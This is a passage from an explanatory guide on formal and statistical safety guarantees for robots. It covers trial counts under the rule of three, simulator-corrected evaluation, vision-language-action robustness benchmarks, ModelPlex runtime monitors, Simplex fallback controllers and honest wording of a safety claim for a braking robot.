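Christoffersen and colleagues prove nothing about the distilled network and leave a formal certificate for it to future work. Their planner follows the rules by construction, but the network breaks one or fails to finish in up to a tenth of familiar floorplans. Since a program generates the floorplans, engineers could generate as many new ones as they like and bound the network's average failure rate in simulation. Unlike the planner's guarantee, this one would allow some rule violations.

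### Choosing a guarantee

| Method | What the user must know in advance | What it guarantees | How cautious the robot becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-system proof | Limits on delay, sensor error, braking and obstacle speed | No collision for which the robot is to blame, within the limits | Very: it allows for every worst case at once |
| Control barrier function | A model of the motion, a safe set and a limit on the estimate's error | The robot stays in the safe set, within the limits | Only near the edge of the set, depending on α |
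| PAC-Bayes bound | That training and new environments come independently from one distribution | A limit on the average failure rate | Not necessarily more cautious, but the stated failure rate is pessimistic |
| Conformal prediction | That new errors are exchangeable with the calibration errors | A stated probability that the next error is within the margin | As cautious as its past errors require |

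For a robot that could injure someone, a hybrid-system proof or a barrier function is usually the better starting point, because an average failure rate of 12% is far too high and an engineer can measure the quantities in these proofs. For an arm that sorts parcels, where a failed grasp wastes a few seconds, a PAC-Bayes bound may be all the owner needs.

These methods can be combined. Conformal prediction can supply the limit on sensor error that the braking proof needs, with a known probability that the limit holds. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, the proof then gives a probability of safety instead of certainty. If the engineers set the margin to the largest overestimate from 13,999 approaches, the overestimate on the next approach exceeds it with a probability of at most one in 14,000. The noise calculation gave the same rate for late braking with a margin of 15 cm, but it assumed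 independent Gaussian errors. The conformal version assumes exchangeability instead, and requires two weeks of data from a robot that makes a thousand approaches a day.

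## Test the robot, monitor the assumptions and word the claim

Each of these guarantees depends on premises about the actual machine, such as brakes that always deliver 1.5 m/s². Engineers can test the robot before it goes to work and monitor some of these premises while it works. They should then tell the owner only what the proof, the monitors and the trials support.

### What clean trials establish

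If a robot fails with probability p on each run, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So after 300 clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The general limit of about 3/n, already used for the perception module, follows because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the usual margin-of-error formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives a margin of zero.

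For a robot that makes a thousand approaches a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean ten collisions a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 clean approaches, which takes a month at that pace. If the robot has one collision during the trials, the upper limit on its failure rate after n approaches rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes 47,000 approaches.

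Robotics researchers usually run far fewer trials. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, put the typical number at under 15 per task. Fifteen trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 18%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% interval for every possible result of ten trials. Ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and seven with anything from 40% to 89%.

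### What voids the count

The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, and several common events break this requirement.

Retraining the policy or making a repair after a collision gives the robot a new failure rate, so the count starts again at zero. A new site can also change the rate, so we can't infer from 30,000 clean approaches to plaster walls how the robot will behave at a glass door.

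Trials that the developers choose can mislead even if nobody means to cheat. Suppose one approach in ten is towards a dark surface, where the robot fails once in 20 attempts. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, but developers who happen to test it only against light walls may never see a failure. Someone outside the team should draw the trials at random from the robot's ordinary work.

Repeating a whole test until it succeeds can also give a misleading result. If a robot fails in 1% of runs, engineers who try 14 sets of 300 runs have about an even chance of getting at least one set without a failure. They therefore have to report every set they started.

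Choosing trials deliberately is still a good way to find weak spots. Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 real trials on three tasks, varying the object's position, the height of the table and the camera's viewpoint. Their method fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next trial based on how much information that trial should add. With a budget of 100 trials, it typically needed 20 to 40 fewer than random testing to map the policy's performance equally well. But the rule of three doesn't apply to trials chosen this way, because they aren't a random sample of the robot's work.

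### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Simulated trials are easy to run, but they can overestimate how often a robot will succeed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an experiment in which robot programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulated copies of real scenes, but in only 62 of 80 on the real robot.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, show how to use such a simulator without inheriting its bias. The engineers draw a large number of situations at random and simulate all of them. They also run the real robot in a random subset, so that each real trial has a simulated partner. Then

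```
estimate = average simulated score
         + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs
```

In the experiment with 80 trials, the average difference is −12.5 percentage points. If a larger set of simulated runs had a success rate of 88%, the corrected estimate would be 75.5%. The simulator's average error cancels, however large it is, because it enters the simulated success rate and the average difference with opposite signs.

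A bad simulator therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but it doesn't save many real trials either. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove that with the best weighting of the simulator, n pairs and k further simulated runs multiply the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² · k/(k + n),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 could save 81% of the real trials, and a correlation of 0.5 only 25%.

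Badithela and colleagues measured smaller savings. They had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photograph. With 60 real trials and a correlation of 0.72, they saved about a quarter of the real trials, although the formula would allow nearly half. They gave the simulator full weight instead of the best weight. Their intervals are valid for any number of trials, while intervals based on an estimated variance can be too narrow when there are few trials. A second policy had a correlation of 0.59 and saved about 20%. When they restricted that policy to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials.

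Pairing isn't possible when engineers can't reproduce a real scene in the simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict the score from a description of the scene, using data from simulators, other sites or older versions of the policy. It then corrects the predictions with trials of the current policy. This reduced the variance by 38.4% in a driving test, though the test used a simulator in place of the real road. The training data only improve the predictor. The scenes and trials in the estimate itself must come from the conditions in which the robot will work.

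Some recent simulators are neural networks that generate video of what the robot would do. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an encouraging correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates across six policies. But a simulator can rank policies correctly and still fail to predict which individual trials will go wrong, and the number of real trials it saves depends on those individual predictions. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) reports this problem in two simulated walking and running tasks. The learned model ranked 45 policies well on both, but its errors on matched trials were almost uncorrelated, and it saved no trials on one task and about a quarter on the other. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a more dangerous error, in which learned simulators showed successful grasps where the robot had failed.

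The rule of three for rare failures still applies however many simulations are run. If a million simulated approaches and 300 real ones all end without a collision, the real robot might still fail in up to 1% of the situations where its simulated copy succeeds. Only more real trials can lower that limit.

Simulation may be more useful while engineers are still developing the robot. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent wrote robot programs in three ways, and each finished program ran in 30 real trials. The program developed in simulation and then transferred to the robot never succeeded. The one developed only on the robot succeeded in 86.7% of trials, and the one whose agent could run simulations to answer specific questions succeeded in all 30. Each method produced only one program, so some of the difference may be luck. Even 30 successes in 30 trials are consistent with a true failure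 rate of nearly 10%.

### How learned policies react to changed conditions

A changed site matters especially for vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs on simulated tabletop tasks, changing one condition at a time. According to *DIVA* (2026), the test set has 10,030 variants, and the standard protocol allows no training on any of them. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models.

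| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting | Layout | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 | 71.8 |

π0 and OpenVLA-OFT look almost equally good under standard conditions, but after a camera move one succeeds about four times as often as the other. A second camera on the robot's wrist, which this test leaves in place, can also make a large difference. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of tasks after the camera move, but a version of it without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8%. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore hides the wrist camera in its own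 experiments, so that the policy can't rely on a view that nobody has disturbed.

The fairly good scores for reworded instructions are misleading, because rewording doesn't affect a policy that doesn't use its instructions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked models for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

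Newer models do better, but the same weaknesses remain. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six of them under most of the same changes. They succeeded in 58% of tasks on average after a camera change and in 60% after a change to the robot, while changes in lighting did little harm. But *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports only 53.5% success for its own model under extreme lighting. That model also still reverts to a task from its training when the instruction asks for a different one. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies under changes that occur while the robot is working. LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 98.5% to 81.8%, and the rate for Anchor-Align, which was designed for robustness, fell from 91.3% to 61.6%.

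A real move usually changes several things at once, and *Colosseum V2* (2026) includes a condition that applies all its visual, verbal and physical changes together. Training data also matter. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy that practised from one demonstration did about as well as one trained on 50, but the policy with 50 did clearly better when the researchers moved the objects by 5 or 10 cm.

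All these benchmarks are simulated, and published tests on real robots are much smaller. *DexEngine* (2026) trained a policy entirely on simulated data and tested it on a real two-handed robot. The policy succeeded in 11 of 15 trials (73%) at the first level of difficulty and 4 of 15 (27%) at the second. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 89% at the first level and from about 11% to 52% at the second.

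Engineers who deploy a VLA should therefore treat a moved camera as a new site. They can check the camera's position against a marker on the robot's frame before every shift, which is much less work than running another 300 trials.

### Checks derived from a proof

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, generates a runtime monitor from a hybrid-system model and its proof. The monitor checks whether the real robot still behaves like the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that it checks both the controller's decisions and the robot's motion.

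ModelPlex checks whether the model allows the change in state over one pass through the control loop. It does the difficult logical work before the robot starts, producing a formula that the robot's processor can evaluate on every pass. A theorem guarantees that the formula is strict enough to preserve the proof's conclusion.

For the braking robot, the processor's delay of up to 0.1 seconds raises the threshold from 1.69 m to 1.89 m. The checks would then include:

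- If the range reading is 1.89 m or less, the command is full braking.
- No more than 0.1 seconds pass between readings, or between a reading and its command.
- While the brakes are fully on and the robot is moving, its speed falls by at least 0.15 m/s every tenth of a second.

If the speed falls only from 2.00 to 1.90 m/s in a tenth of a second, the brakes are delivering 1 m/s² instead of 1.5. The monitor detects this, but the robot is already braking as hard as it can. The engineers should therefore also test the brakes at the start of every shift, when there is nothing in front of the robot.

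Noise makes the checks weaker, because the monitor has access only to readings, not true distances. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to this case. The monitor must accept any readings that are consistent with some true state, given the error limits. Suppose the range sensor is assumed to be off by at most 15 cm in either direction. A robot driving at 2 m/s towards a stationary obstacle gets 20 cm closer between readings. Sensor errors can add up to 30 cm to the change between two readings, so the reading can rise by at most 10 cm. A larger rise shows that an error was too big or that the obstacle moved.

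If the sensor's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm, this check misses more than 99% of the dangerous overestimates. The sensor overestimates by more than 15 cm about once in 740 readings, but the reading rises by more than 10 cm only about once in 90,000.

### A simple controller in reserve

ModelPlex detects when the model is wrong, while the Simplex architecture mainly protects a robot from faults in its own complicated software. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Simplex combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple controller with a safety proof, and a decision module that switches between them.

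The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls the states where it can do so "recoverable". To allow for the time until the next check, designers can shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the robot could move in one step, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes. The braking rule already works this way. A VLA could steer the robot freely until a reading reached 1.89 m, and the brakes would then take over. The braking proof would hold for any steering network, including a retrained one.

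In the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control once it takes over, so the robot would stay stopped in front of the first wall it approached. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) add a rule for returning control to the network, and retrain the network on the commands that caused the switch. One of their examples is a rover crossing a field of obstacles. The braking robot would need a similar rule, such as letting the network turn the stationary robot until the path ahead is clear.

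The backup controller doesn't always need a proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains the general idea, which is to compute a safe backup trajectory while the robot runs and keep the latest one ready. Even a neural network can then serve as the backup controller, but the checks still need a correct model of how the robot moves.

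### Undetected dangers and unsafe fallbacks

Neither method detects a glass door that the range sensor misses. The readings match the model's predictions for a clear corridor, so ModelPlex detects no mismatch and the Simplex decision module does not trigger braking.

A fault that affects the monitor and the controller together can also escape both methods. If the network and the decision module use the same range sensor, a dirty lens gives both bad readings. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor, because copies of one system tend to share its design faults. An ultrasonic sensor, for example, can detect glass. The monitor's processor may also freeze. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the safety guarantee requires the decision module and the safety controller to run correctly in every cycle. If the monitor on the braking robot missed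 a cycle, a separate timer could stop the robot by cutting power to its spring-applied brakes.

Sometimes the fallback itself is unsafe. If a person steps out 0.8 m in front of the robot, the robot is no longer in a recoverable state, and full braking begins too late. Stopping can also cause an accident. A two-wheeled balancing robot falls over without power, a tall load may tip forward under full braking, and a robot that stops in a forklift lane may be hit from behind. The braking proof covers none of these accidents because it only requires that the robot not drive into the obstacle ahead. Engineers should test the emergency stop with the heaviest and tallest loads, and may need a different fallback in some places, such as leaving the forklift lane before stopping.

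### A claim for the braking robot

The owner needs all this in a form that makes clear when the guarantee applies. The trial results and version number here are invented.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Theorem | If the robot's first reading is above 1.89 m and it brakes fully at the first reading of 1.89 m or less, it stops before it touches a stationary obstacle ahead. |
| Margins | Speed up to 2 m/s, 0.1 s between readings, 0.1 s of processing, distance overestimates up to 15 cm, braking of at least 1.5 m/s². |
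| Monitored assumptions | Speed and both delays in every cycle. Braking strength at the start of each shift and at every full stop. |
| Unmonitored assumptions | Obstacles reflect the sensor's beam and stand at its height. Overestimates stay within 15 cm. The floor grips as well everywhere as it does where the brakes are tested. |
| Trial evidence | In 30,000 approaches with software version 12, which an outside tester drew at random from the robot's work in this building, it touched nothing. The contact rate there is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. |
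| Withdrawal | Any contact with an obstacle, any failed check, or any change to the sensor, brakes, tyres, floor or building withdraws the claim. New steering software withdraws the trial evidence only. |

If the sensor's errors are Gaussian, some overestimates will exceed 15 cm. The theorem doesn't cover those readings, so the owner has to rely on the trials for them.

An overclaimed version might be: "The robot is mathematically proven never to hit anything and has passed 30,000 safety tests." "Never" leaves out the margins, and "anything" includes glass doors and people who walk into the robot's path. The 30,000 tests sound as if they covered every building and every future version of the software. This version also lists no event after which it should be withdrawn, so an owner who relies on it has no reason to stop using the robot when a contractor waxes the floor. An owner with the full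 claim would take the robot out of service until the engineers had retested its brakes.
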